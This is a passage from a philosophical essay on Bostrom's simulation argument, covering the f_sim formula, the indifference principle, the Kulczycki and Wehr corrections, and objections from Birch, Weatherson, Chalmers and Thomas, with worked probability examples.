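f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

Suppose that a tenth of civilizations reach the posthuman stage (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). Out of 1,000 civilizations, 100 reach the posthuman stage and one of them runs simulations. That one civilization adds 1,000,000 simulated histories to the 1,000 unsimulated ones, so the fraction of people who are simulated (f_sim) is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

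| f_P | f_I | N_I | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | one in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.999999 |

Because N_I is so large, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. f_P is close to 0: almost no civilization at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to 0: almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations.
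3. f_sim is close to 1: almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The third row of the table shows that how we read "close to" matters. With a million simulations per interested civilization, two fractions of one in a thousand are enough to bring f_sim down to a half. Someone who would not call one in a thousand "close to 0" could then reject all three statements. This gets harder as N_I grows, because at least one of the fractions has to be smaller to keep f_sim from getting close to 1.

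If nearly all civilizations fail to mature, ours probably will too, unless we have evidence that we are special. Bostrom thinks the most natural explanation would be some powerful and dangerous technology, such as self-replicating machines that feed on living things. The failure need not come soon, and humanity might fail without going extinct, either by collapsing into primitive societies and staying there or by remaining near its present level for a very long time.

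Advanced civilizations would have to be remarkably alike for almost all of them to lack interest in running ancestor simulations. If they all came to regard the simulations as cruel, each would also have to enforce a ban, since one rich dissenter could run millions. Bostrom is not sure they would consider the simulations cruel, because we tend to think it good that the human race exists. They might instead lose the desire to run them, because they may learn nothing from simulated history and could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly.

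*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* offers a more self-interested motive for not running simulations. A simulated civilization might run simulations of its own, whose inhabitants might do the same, and the computers at the base level would have to run them all. If those computers are finite, further simulations will eventually overload them, and everyone who depends on them may vanish. Simulators might also protect themselves by shutting down any simulated civilization that begins to simulate others. So a civilization that cares about its survival and cannot tell whether it is simulated has a strong reason not to run simulations. The paper concludes that lack of interest in running them is highly probable and that the simulation argument therefore lends little support to the claim that we are simulated.

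This motive weakens as more civilizations act on it. If they all refrain, hardly anyone is simulated, and a civilization that realizes this has little to fear from running a simulation. The paper credits Preston Greene with noticing that the expected utility of creating simulations is unstable in this way. Almost all civilizations would also have to refrain for f_sim to be low. In the worked example, 99% of posthuman civilizations refrain, and f_sim is still 0.999.

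### The bland indifference principle

A person could accept that 99.9% of people are simulated and still ask what that has to do with them. Bostrom connects the two with a rule about credence (Cr):

Cr(I am simulated, given that f_sim = x) = x.

The rule applies only to someone who has no information that makes their own experiences more or less likely to be simulated than other human experiences. Bostrom calls it a "bland" indifference principle because it requires so little.

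Bostrom's indifference principle is easiest to accept when the simulated people have exactly the same experiences as oneself, because those experiences then cannot show whether one is simulated. Most people in an ancestor simulation would lead lives quite unlike the reader's, but Bostrom argues that this makes no difference. He compares being simulated to carrying a hidden genetic sequence. Suppose that x per cent of people have a sequence S in their "junk" DNA, that S has no noticeable effects, and that nobody knows of any trait that goes with it. Someone who has not had a gene test should have x per cent credence that they carry S. Their memories and tastes differ from everyone else's, but the differences are irrelevant because they have no known connection with S.

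Bostrom's other analogy is a bet. If everyone in the worked example bets that they are simulated, 999 in 1,000 win. In the FAQ, Bostrom uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that we may live before anybody has run the simulations. That is possible, but simulated people have just as much reason to say it, and if everyone says it, almost all of them are wrong.

Another argument uses the limiting case. If everybody were simulated, anyone could deduce that they were simulated. It would be odd for a person's credence in being simulated to stay low while the share of people who are simulated rose through 99%, 99.9% and 99.9999%, and then jump to certainty at 100%.

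Stronger indifference principles, which require people to spread credence evenly over any hypotheses they cannot choose between, lead to contradictions. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, spreading credence evenly over side length gives a chance of one half that the next cube's side is under 50 centimetres, but spreading it evenly over volume gives a chance of one eighth. Bostrom's principle avoids this problem because it covers only the question of which observer one is, and observers, unlike lengths and volumes, can be counted.

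Some philosophers reject even the bland version. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects that no physical process assigns a person to either a biological life or an identical simulated one, so there is no objective chance for the credence to match. On this view, a person may be confident that they are simulated, and may just as well be confident that they are not, so the argument establishes very little by itself. The DNA case is different, because inheritance distributes S among the population. But the betting argument still has some force, because the lack of a random process is not enough to justify a rule permitting confidence that would mislead 999 people in 1,000. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, distinguishes five readings of the principle and argues that none can support Bostrom's conclusion. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects to what the argument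 presupposes about our evidence.

### The difference from the Doomsday argument

Readers often suspect that the bland principle is the one behind the Doomsday argument, which tries to show from our place in history that humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. Suppose that the number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two seem equally likely at first. Our place in the order of births is around 100 billion. A random draw is a thousand times more likely to pick any particular person from 200 billion people than from 200 trillion. So people who treat themselves as random draws should become about 99.9% confident in the smaller total.

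Bostrom points out that the Doomsday argument requires us to reason as if we might be anyone who ever lives, although we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only when people do not know which group they belong to. It therefore lets us be unsure whether we are simulated, but it does not let us ignore a date that we know. In the DNA analogy, someone following the Doomsday argument would estimate their chance of having S from its frequency in the population, even after seeing their own test result.

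Philosophers disagree about whether the simulation argument is better than the Doomsday argument. Lewis (2013) argues that the two differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the Doomsday argument to fail. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* instead uses Doomsday-style reasoning to argue that we are not simulated. It maintains that this reasoning needs no indifference principle and relies on a sounder reference class, the group of observers a person counts themselves among.

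### What Bostrom concludes

The formula and the bland principle together show that certain beliefs are inconsistent with each other, not that we are simulated. Someone who is 50% confident that many civilizations mature and run ancestor simulations should be about 50% confident of being simulated. Likewise, someone who expects our descendants to run millions of ancestor simulations should not feel sure that we live at the base level.

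Bostrom's 2003 paper recommends dividing credence "roughly evenly" among the three options, which gives about a one-in-three chance that we are simulated. In 2009 Bostrom complained that a critic had misread the argument as a case for believing that we are in a simulation. He added that we probably are not, which is consistent with the one-in-three figure. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports a similar figure from Chalmers, roughly 25%. Thomas (2022) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that each of us is much more likely to be simulated than not.

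The even division has a weaker basis than the rest of the argument. The bland principle does not support it, because that principle concerns which observer one might be, and the three options are hypotheses about the world. Bostrom offers the even division as a sensible response to ignorance, which is reasonable, but the figure of one in three depends on how one lists the options. If a universal ban on simulations and a universal loss of interest counted separately, there would be four options, each with a probability of one in four. The cube factory example has the same problem.

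Evidence could change how likely each option seems. If our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, early failure would look less likely and the other two options more likely. If we went on to run ancestor simulations ourselves, early failure and lack of interest would become very hard to believe, and Bostrom thinks we would have to conclude that we are simulated.

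### The error in the averages

Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). Nobody had pointed it out in print in the previous eight years. The mistake is cancelling H. An ancestor simulation has as many people as the early history of the civilization that runs it, whereas H is an average over all civilizations, including those that never run one. If the civilizations that run simulations tend to have short early histories, their simulations contain fewer people than the formula assumes.

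Imagine 100 civilizations. In 99 of them, 100 billion people live before the posthuman stage, and each of these civilizations then runs 1,000 ancestor simulations. The remaining one never matures, but lasts so long that 10¹⁸ people live in it. Here f_P is 0.99, f_I is 1 and N_I is 1,000, so the formula gives

f_sim = 990 / 991 ≈ 0.999.

Counting people gives a very different answer: only about 0.01 of them are simulated. The simulations contain 99 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 9.9 × 10¹⁵ people, while about 10¹⁸ people live unsimulated lives, nearly all of them in the one giant civilization. All three of Bostrom's options are therefore false, because almost every civilization matures, every mature one runs simulations, and hardly anyone is simulated.

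Bostrom and Kulczycki propose two independent repairs. One adds the assumption that civilizations that run few or no simulations do not have astronomically larger early populations than those that run many. They suggest limiting the ratio to one million, which the giant civilization in the example exceeds by a factor of ten. The assumption is fairly plausible. If simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people in their early histories, civilizations that run few or no simulations would need more than 10¹⁷ on average to break the limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take five million generations, or some 100 million years. In that time, a species like ours would surely die out or develop the technology to run simulations.

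The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Everybody in a history can be ranked by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor to run at one megahertz, and at most one person has any given rank. Suppose that your rank is one billion. If all 100 civilizations in the example invent such a processor, there are 100 unsimulated people with your rank and 99 × 1,000 = 99,000 simulated ones. The simulated share is 99,000/99,100, which is again 0.999. The giant civilization no longer distorts the result, because nearly all of its people know that they do not have your rank.

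This repair works only if we know nothing else that suggests we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such knowledge. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations always learn to run ancestor simulations within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulation whose inhabitants fail to do so within a few years. We have had such processors for decades and still cannot run ancestor simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not in one.

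### Errors in the repairs

According to *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (Wehr, 2017), both repairs have problems of their own, which Wehr found while trying to write the argument in formal logic. Bostrom and Kulczycki write that the other civilizations may be up to a million times larger than those that run simulations, but their proof of the assumption about size requires them to be at most N/1,000,000 times as large, where N is the number of simulations that counts as "significant". If N is 10,000, the other civilizations must be at least a hundred times smaller than those that run simulations.

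Wehr calculates how large N has to be with the limit in the text. The proof reads "close to" as 1% or 99%. Consider, then, a world on the borderline. For every civilization that runs N simulations, 99 posthuman civilizations run none, and 9,900 civilizations never mature. That makes 9,999 others, each of which may have a million times as many people. Measured in populations of the simulating civilization, the unsimulated people come to 1 + 9,999 × 10⁶. Simulated people have to outnumber them by more than 99 to 1, so

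N > 99 × (1 + 9,999 × 10⁶) = 989,901,000,099.

A "significant number" of simulations therefore means almost a trillion. On this reading, a civilization that ran 900 billion ancestor simulations would count as not interested in running them. This makes the option that posthuman civilizations are not interested much easier to believe and much less surprising.

A planet-sized computer at full power could run a trillion ancestor simulations, at 10³⁶ operations each, in about 12 days. Wehr suspects that few civilizations with such a computer would run even 200, because specifying a single realistic history would take immense effort for little gain, and because most of their people would be horrified by the suffering involved. Both Wehr's suspicion and Bostrom's doubts about a universal ban are guesses about motives.

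Wehr finds two faults in the repair based on birth rank. Bostrom and Kulczycki require that a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations contain somebody in our position. Wehr objects that this fraction matters only relative to the corresponding fraction among other histories. The correction seems small, because if at least a tenth of the simulating histories contain such a person, the fraction among the others can be at most ten times as large.

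The more serious fault is that a birth rank leaves out too much of what we know, such as that we live on a single planet with nuclear arsenals that could destroy our civilization. If civilizations like that seldom survive to run simulations, people who see such arsenals are less likely to be simulated than their birth rank alone would suggest. A proper description of our position has to include everything that bears on whether our civilization will last, and nobody knows how common simulations are among civilizations that fit the full description.

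Wehr proves a corrected version, in which the reader chooses the thresholds. Its simplest form rests on two assumptions: that more than half of posthuman civilizations run at least 200 ancestor simulations, and that people in our position are no more common in the civilizations that run fewer. It follows that either there is at least a 99% chance that humanity will be destroyed before the posthuman stage, or we are more likely than not to be simulated. The argument is valid, but both assumptions are open to doubt, and making one more plausible tends to make the other less plausible or the conclusion weaker.

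All these calculations also assume a finite number of people. In an infinite universe with infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, the fraction f_sim is undefined. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests drawing a sphere around the base-level computer that runs our simulation, finding the fraction within it, and taking the limit as the sphere grows. Cosmologists need a measure like this anyway, since in a large enough universe every possible observation occurs somewhere.

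### From ancestor simulators to the mugger's simulator

Even with its errors repaired, the argument supports only simulators bound by the physics we observe, because its evidence about computing power comes from that physics. Those physical laws limit how many people anyone could simulate. On the lower estimate for the brain, simulating a 50-year life takes about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Bostrom and Kulczycki say that a civilization might last many millions of years and colonize many millions of planets. If it turned 100 million planets into computers that each performed 10⁴² operations per second and ran them for 100 million years, it could simulate about 2 × 10⁴² lives. Bostrom also cites a theoretical limit of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. If every kilogram of 100 million Earth-sized planets reached that limit, the total would rise to about 10⁷⁶ lives, still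 fewer than the number of atoms in the known universe.

An elaborate enough story could make even a threat to 10⁴² or 10⁵⁰ people negligible. No civilization of the kind Bostrom describes could simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

Bostrom says in the 2003 paper that the world outside the simulation might have different physics, and he allows in the FAQ that it might permit far more powerful computers. The argument leaves this possibility open, but no premise makes it probable. If we knew we were simulated, we could infer that the outside world permits simulations and contains at least one, but not that it has unlimited computing power.

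The formula also gives no reason to think the outside world is vast. With f_P = 0.1 and f_I = 0.01, a million simulations per interested civilization already make f_sim 0.999. Replacing the million with 3↑↑↑↑3 would raise f_sim by no more than 0.001. Independent reason to believe in computers of that size would strengthen the case that we are simulated, because virtually every civilization would then have to fail early or lack interest in running simulations for us to be unsimulated. But we could not infer from our being simulated that such computers exist.

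Simulators need not resemble our descendants. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue that if we are simulated, alien civilizations are more likely to be responsible. Bostrom accepts that simulators might create people and worlds very different from their own, but he focuses on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid for them. It is less clear that a person should spread credence evenly over observers whose experiences are nothing alike. The 3↑↑↑↑3 people the mugger threatens to create and kill are not part of anyone's ancestral history, and a principle about people with experiences like ours does not show that they could exist.

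The argument also assumes very little about what simulators want, beyond a wish to run histories like their own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel posted a reply from Bostrom on his blog as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011). In it, Bostrom wrote that to go much further we would have to think about the motives of advanced civilizations, and that we should be diffident about our ability to work them out. The mugger's story depends on a simulator with a very specific motive, who cares whether one man in the street receives five dollars and is willing to kill over it.

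Ancestor simulators would certainly have power over the people they simulate. Bostrom compares them to gods, since they could watch everything in our world and break its physical laws, and they could presumably end it. A mugger who claimed to speak for one could therefore threaten the roughly eight billion people alive today without assuming anything about the size of the outside world. If the victim thinks there is a one in three chance that we are simulated, paying would save at least one life in expectation only if, given that we are simulated, there were at least about one chance in 2.7 billion that the mugger spoke for a simulator and that paying would stop it from carrying out the threat. The victim can judge that chance much as they would judge any other unlikely story from a stranger.

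Bostrom's argument does not make a stranger who claims power from outside the simulation more believable. Bostrom notes that people should not think they are in a simulation of a single mind unless such simulations outnumber complete ones by about 100 billion to one, because each complete simulation contains about that many people. Similar counting applies to those who hear a mugger's story, who need to consider what share of such stories are true. A faithful ancestor simulation would reproduce the frauds of the original history. Even if simulators sometimes send a genuine messenger, running ten times as many simulations would produce ten times as many messengers and ten times as many frauds, so the share of true stories would stay the same.

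## What a person who may be simulated can know

Bostrom's estimates of what an advanced civilization could compute rely on physics, and physicists make all their measurements inside the world that may be simulated. If our world is a simulation, its laws are whatever the simulators chose, and the machine that runs it may obey different ones. So anyone who concludes from the argument that they are simulated seems to lose their reason for accepting its premises.

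### Birch's three claims about evidence

Birch (2012) makes this difficulty precise in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*. To show that advanced civilizations could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations, Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the physical limits of computation. To apply the bland indifference principle, he needs us to have no evidence about whether we are simulated, which rules out even evidence that we have physical human hands. Birch adds that we know our own bodies at least as well as we know the limits of computation, which is hard to deny. These three claims cannot all be true, because if we have no evidence that our hands are physical, the third claim implies that we lack good evidence about the limits of computation too.

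Birch would give up the second claim and say that we do have evidence of being flesh and blood. Bostrom's three options would remain, but we could no longer use them to judge how likely we are to be simulated. In the DNA analogy, someone who noticed they had a symptom of sequence S would rely on the symptom and ignore how common S is in the population.

Bostrom could give up the first claim instead. In the FAQ he considers two cases. If we are simulated, then simulations exist, however reliable our physics is. If we are not, our evidence about computers is accurate and the original argument applies. Chalmers gives a similar reply in *Online Appendices for Reality+*. If our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, we are probably simulated, because that is the most likely way for it to mislead us. If it is not, the original argument implies that we are probably simulated.

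The second case is the weak point. Readers put much the same reply to Birch in *[Paper] On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, an online discussion of the paper, and Birch answered that anyone who assumes their evidence is accurate has made it much less likely that they are simulated. They can't then reason as if they had no idea which group they belonged to. Chalmers's first case is also open to doubt, because we could be wrong about computers without being simulated, for example by underestimating how much computing a mind takes.

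Birch changes the DNA story to test whether the two-case reply supports any particular credence. You hear that 60% of people carry S, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you carry S must be at least 0.6. If you have no grounds for thinking that you are a non-carrier, you have no grounds for trusting the figure. If you do have such grounds, you have evidence about yourself and shouldn't rely on frequencies.

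Suppose you are equally likely to live in either of two towns, each with 100 people. In the first town 60 people carry S, and in the second 20 do. You hear that 60% of your town carries S. Non-carriers always hear the true figure. If carriers always hear "60%", whatever the truth, then 40 non-carriers in the first town and all 80 carriers across the two towns hear it, so your credence that you carry S should be 80/120, or two thirds. If carriers always hear the wrong figure, then only the 40 non-carriers in the first town and the 20 carriers in the second hear "60%", and your credence should be one third. So the report doesn't by itself set a minimum for your credence. You would also need to know how often carriers hear the same report, just as a person who may be simulated would need to know how often simulated people find evidence like ours.

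That leaves the claim that we know our bodies at least as well as we know the limits of computation. One way to deny it is to hold that those limits are the same whatever computers are made of, so that studying simulated computers is as good as studying real ones. But Birch points out that Bostrom himself says computers made of nuclear matter or plasma might be faster than ordinary ones. Another way is to argue that a machine that simulates a powerful computer must be at least as powerful itself, which would set a lower limit on the simulators' computing power. But the simulators would only have to make a powerful computer seem possible to somebody, without simulating one. Nobody has built a planet-sized computer, and a calculation on paper about what one could do takes very little computing power to simulate. Birch concludes that a simulated person could safely infer only that at least one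 civilization was able to run at least one simulation.

Bostrom's argument would be stronger if simulated people usually had accurate evidence about computing, even if they were mistaken about their bodies. Birch sees no reason to expect this, because simulators might enjoy inventing worlds whose physical laws allow more computing than their own do. This objection is weaker against ancestor simulations. A simulation that faithfully reproduced its makers' history would also have to reproduce their physicists' discoveries, so its inhabitants would be right about the physics of the base level. But we would then need a reason to think that faithful histories are the kind of simulation we should worry about being in.

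### What experience might reveal

Weatherson attacks the indifference principle more directly by asking what general rule it is an instance of. The rule cannot be that our credence in having a property should always match the share of people who have it. Someone who loves spaghetti westerns should be confident of loving them, even if they know that few people do.

Restricting the rule to properties that we are unsure of having does not save it. Suppose a woman stubbed her toe last night while rocking in a chair, drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Almost certainly, nobody else has ever had quite that experience. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either an unsimulated person who has had the experience or a simulated person who has not. If more than 90% of people are simulated, then more than 85% are sumans, because hardly anyone has had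 the experience. The woman does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman. Under the rule, she should be more than 90% confident that she is simulated and more than 85% confident that she is a suman. But a simulated suman has not had the experience. Her credence that she had it must therefore be below 25%, even though she remembers it clearly.

The natural response is that "suman" is an artificial category and that the toe is obviously relevant to it. Weatherson agrees about the toe, but denies that any purely formal restriction will exclude "suman" and keep "simulated", because each can be defined in terms of the other. Bostrom needs to claim that the woman's evidence, meaning everything she has experienced, is equally likely whether or not she is simulated. Birch notes that Bostrom, in a reply to Weatherson, agreed that the principle governs credence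 only before a person takes such evidence into account.

Weatherson doubts that our experience is neutral in this way. On some theories of perception, what a person sees is part of their evidence, so someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one, even if neither can tell the difference. On another theory, which Weatherson takes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, our evidence consists of the stimulation of our sense organs. A simulated person has simulated sense organs rather than real ones, so anyone with such evidence is not simulated.

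Even if no single experience were evidence about whether we are simulated, all of them together might be. If two fair coins are tossed, learning how either one landed does not change the probability that they match, but learning how both landed settles whether they do. Weatherson also suspects a simple fallacy. We may have no reason to think that our experiences are likelier for unsimulated people, but this is not a reason to think that they are equally likely for simulated and unsimulated people.

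Weatherson concludes that someone can be confident of being unsimulated without breaking any rule of reasoning, even if they know that most people are simulated, but not that we must be confident. On the theories of perception behind this view, simulated people would be wrong to cite what they see as evidence, yet they would do so with just as much conviction and have no way to discover the mistake. Weatherson accepts this consequence, arguing that people do not always know what their evidence is.

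### Eyes and tables made of computation

Chalmers argues that simulated people do have eyes. A child in a lifelong simulation learns the word "eye" from the eyes around them, which are patterns in a computation, so the word refers to those patterns. "I have eyes" is therefore true for both simulated and unsimulated people, so knowing it does not help anyone work out which they are. The same goes for a table, which holds up plates in the simulated kitchen and is as real as anything else there.

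The reply also affects Birch's example, because if Chalmers is right, we could have sensory evidence that we have hands and still be simulated. To rule out being simulated, we would need evidence that our hands are not made of computation, and it is much less obvious that looking at them provides any.

Chalmers (2024) makes three claims: simulated objects are real, we can't know we are not in a simulation, and a life in one can be good. The first claim is meant to keep the second from leading to doubt about everything. According to Chalmers, Terry Horgan rejects the claim about objects, and Christopher Peacocke rejects the claims about objects and knowledge. Schneider (2024) argues in *Illusory World Skepticism* that the sceptical threat is genuine, because the simulator might be an AI that sets out to deceive the inhabitants of an entire simulated universe.

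Chalmers's reply defends Bostrom against the objection about hands and eyes, but it does not defend his evidence about computers. By the same reasoning, when a simulated person says "computer", the word refers to simulated computers. Their engineers could be right about the limits of those machines and still know nothing about the machine running the simulation. The reply is also less convincing for remote things. As Thomas observes, Chalmers acknowledges that simulated people could more easily be mistaken about what lies beyond their immediate surroundings, since the simulators need not have computed it.

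### Losing one's place, and doubting the map

Unlike ordinary scepticism, a simulation argument has to raise doubts in people who start from the normal picture of the world, and it could do this in two different ways.

A simulation argument might show that our picture of the world contains many people we could be. Suppose Ana expects her descendants to run 1,000 simulations of her century. If each contained an exact duplicate of her, she could not tell from her experience which of the 1,001 people she was. But suppose a fire will destroy all records of her street, so that no simulation will contain a street quite like it. Ana's picture of the world still has about 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, but only one person in it sees what she sees, and that person is unsimulated. To be unsure which person she is, she would have to ignore what her street looks like while still relying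 on what she believes about the number of simulations. Birch objects to this kind of selective scepticism. Nearly all real ancestor simulations would differ from the original in details like Ana's street.

The more promising way is to ask why Ana believes in that world rather than a similar one. Another world could also have one original century and 1,000 simulations of it, but with her street in the first simulation and not in the original. In a third world, the street could be in the second simulation instead, and so on for each of the 1,000 simulations. Before Ana looked out of her window, she would have had no reason to think this street was more likely to be in the original than in any particular simulation. Counting the world she first had in mind, there are 1,001 worlds that contain what she sees. If she gives them equal credence, that first world gets at most 1/1,001.

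The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is harder to use against her in this way. It replaces her world with one of a completely different kind, which she may have thought far less probable from the start, whereas the other 1,000 worlds contain the same kinds of things as the one she already believed in.

This version loses an advantage that Bostrom claims for the bland principle, which is that it applies only to the question of which observer one is. Ana has to compare the starting probabilities of whole worlds, and rules of indifference can give conflicting answers there, as the cube factory example shows. The comparison also gives her a reason not to believe that she is an unsimulated person in a world full of simulations, but she could respond by doubting that there will be many simulations.

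### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas argues that this way out is more limited than it seems. The usual argument that we are probably simulated needs the premise that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Bostrom gives that premise a credence of only about one third, and it is hard to see what could raise it much. Even if we found that the simulated people our own civilization had created outnumbered us, we could infer the overall ratio from this only if we lived at the base level, which is what the argument calls into question.

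So Thomas instead uses the premise that *if I am unsimulated*, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. The condition removes the circularity because, if we live at the base level, our physics and history are good evidence about it. The expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is almost certainly zero. For example, if there is one chance in 1,000 that our descendants will run a million simulations of our century, and otherwise they will run none, the expected ratio is 1,000.

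The argument then uses an inequality:

odds that I am simulated, given my evidence ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in my reference class, given my evidence and that I am unsimulated.

The odds here are the probability that I am simulated divided by the probability that I am not. Thomas's reference class is, roughly, people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. Any class that makes the premises true will do, so there is no need to find the one correct class.

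One of those premises is calibration. If one smoker in 15 develops lung cancer, and all you know is that you smoke, your odds of developing it are 1 to 14. Likewise, if all you know is that you belong to the reference class and that it has r simulated people for every unsimulated one, your odds of being simulated are r to 1. This is close to Bostrom's indifference principle, and anyone who rejects that will reject calibration too. Calibration has to exclude artificial descriptions such as "is me". One person in eight billion is me, as Thomas remarks, but I can still be certain that I am that person.

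Thomas illustrates the inequality with two possibilities. Given that I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that the reference class contains no simulated people, and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

To find the odds, I assign one unit of probability to the case in which the ratio is 100 and I am unsimulated. The case in which the ratio is 0 and I am unsimulated is nine times as likely, so it gets nine units. By calibration, if the ratio is 100, I am 100 times as likely to be simulated as not, so the case in which the ratio is 100 and I am simulated gets 100 units.

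| Ratio of simulated to unsimulated people | I am | Units of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unsimulated | 9 |
| 100 | unsimulated | 1 |
| 100 | simulated | 100 |

The odds that I am simulated are at least 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. They could be higher because the table leaves out worlds where everyone in the reference class is simulated.

The general proof follows the same steps. For every ratio r, calibration gives

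P(simulated and ratio r) = r × P(unsimulated and ratio r).

The sum of these over all values of r is at most P(simulated). Dividing both by P(unsimulated) shows that the odds of being simulated are at least as large as the expected ratio conditional on being unsimulated.

In the example, if I assume that I am unsimulated, the world with 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one has a probability of only 10%. Without that assumption, it has 101 of the table's 110 units, or about 92%. So the belief that most people are simulated, which is a premise of the usual argument, is a conclusion of Thomas's.

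### Ways to resist

Ana might object that she should lower the 10%. She has just learned that she is very unlikely to be an unsimulated person among many simulated ones, so perhaps she should cut the probability of that case and leave the others alone. The inequality allows this. To keep a credence of one half that she is unsimulated, she needs an expected ratio of at most 1, so she must lower the chance of a ratio of 100 from 10% to at most 1%. For a ratio of a million, she must lower it to at most one in a million.

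The mathematics shows that she must give up at least one of her opinions, but not which one. But the 10% was an estimate of what people like us would do with powerful computers, and it was already conditional on our being unsimulated. To cut it to one in a million, she would have to claim to know a great deal about our descendants, based on an argument that contains no information about them. It is unclear whether that is worse than accepting Thomas's conclusion, which has the odd consequence of turning a modest doubt about what our descendants will do into near-certainty that we are simulated.

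Thomas's remaining premise, admissibility, is that once I know I belong to the reference class, the rest of my evidence makes no difference to the odds that I am simulated, or to the expected ratio if I am not. My name and address seem irrelevant. But some people think simulators would favour famous or exciting lives, in which case a dull life would be evidence that I am not simulated. Thomas cites Bostrom's reply that such considerations are weak and speculative, and adds that a dull life might be part of a whole world simulated for somebody else's sake.

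The choice of reference class involves a trade-off. If the class includes only people with exactly my evidence, I have no further evidence to consider, so admissibility is guaranteed, but the class may contain no simulated people. If it includes nearly everyone who has ever lived, the proportion of simulated people may be high, but much of what I know about myself could affect how likely I am to be one of them.

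The two towns show that Thomas can accept Birch's point about the altered DNA story and still have an argument, provided that the simulated people our descendants might create would include enough people with evidence like ours. Let the reference class be the people who hear "60%". All the non-carriers in this class are in the first town. If carriers always hear the wrong figure, no carrier in the first town hears "60%", so the first town's ratio of carriers to non-carriers in this class is 0 and the inequality sets no minimum. If carriers always hear "60%", that ratio is 60 to 40, so the odds of being a carrier must be at least 1.5 to 1, and the actual odds are 2 to 1.

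### A vast and mostly lifeless universe

Thomas finds an objection from astronomy the most interesting. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is over ten billion years old and that vast stretches of it were lifeless for billions of years. Most simulated worlds would probably not be like this, because it is easier to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest look vast and empty.

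If the reference class includes only people whose world really is vast and mostly lifeless, it will contain few simulated people, and the expected ratio will be low. If the class is not restricted in this way, admissibility fails, because we have further evidence, the vast and lifeless universe, that favours our being unsimulated. Weatherson makes the same point about perception. Chalmers's reply, that a simulated eye may be an eye, does not cover this example, because ten billion years that nobody simulated did not happen.

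One answer is that our evidence is only that the universe *looks* vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators could make it look the same to the people they simulate, so adding this evidence to the description of the class would not lower the ratio much. This answer depends on a theory of evidence that Weatherson rejects and that Thomas would also prefer not to rely on.

Another answer allows that evidence can include facts about the world, but denies that we know the universe is vast and lifeless. Thomas takes the idea from Bostrom, who argued that where most people are simulated, "illusions are ubiquitous" and nobody can simply trust appearances. Thomas cannot assume that most people are simulated, so the argument starts only from how things appear, including the appearance of a vast and lifeless universe. If the expected ratio for people with such appearances is high, the inequality implies that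 they are probably simulated, and so their universe is probably not what it seems. They may therefore not count as knowing that it is vast and lifeless. Thomas admits to having no compelling argument for this last step, but considers it defensible.

Thomas also offers a fallback position. Perhaps an unsimulated astronomer does have evidence that favours being unsimulated. The astronomer could still be wise to doubt this, because general appearances suggest the opposite and people can misjudge what they know. So the astronomer might reasonably give high odds to being simulated, despite having evidence to the contrary. This conclusion is weaker than the one Thomas set out to prove, and it concedes a good deal to Weatherson.

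### Discovering simulations

Suppose somebody finds a secret laboratory that is running quadrillions of simulations of whole worlds. According to Thomas, both Bostrom and Greene have claimed that this should make the finder confident of being simulated. Thomas disagrees. A discovery changes the odds according to the rule

new odds = old odds × P(discovery if simulated) / P(discovery if unsimulated),

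so it raises them only if simulated people are more likely to make it.

Simulated people may well be less likely than unsimulated people to find simulations in their own world. Thomas credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lewis's *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument* (2013). In Thomas's example, people in a base-level world create 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more, and those contain none. Of the 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds, 10,000, or 99%, contain no simulations. Someone who finds simulations in their own world learns that it is not one of those 10,000.

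If every world has the same number of people, the odds of being simulated are 10,100 to 1 before the discovery. The discovery rules out every world except the base level and the 100 directly below it, so the odds fall to 100 to 1. This is about a hundredfold drop, although in this example one is still probably simulated. The example also assumes that this arrangement of worlds exists. For someone who had doubted that such simulations were possible, the discovery would also remove that doubt, so it could raise or lower the odds overall.

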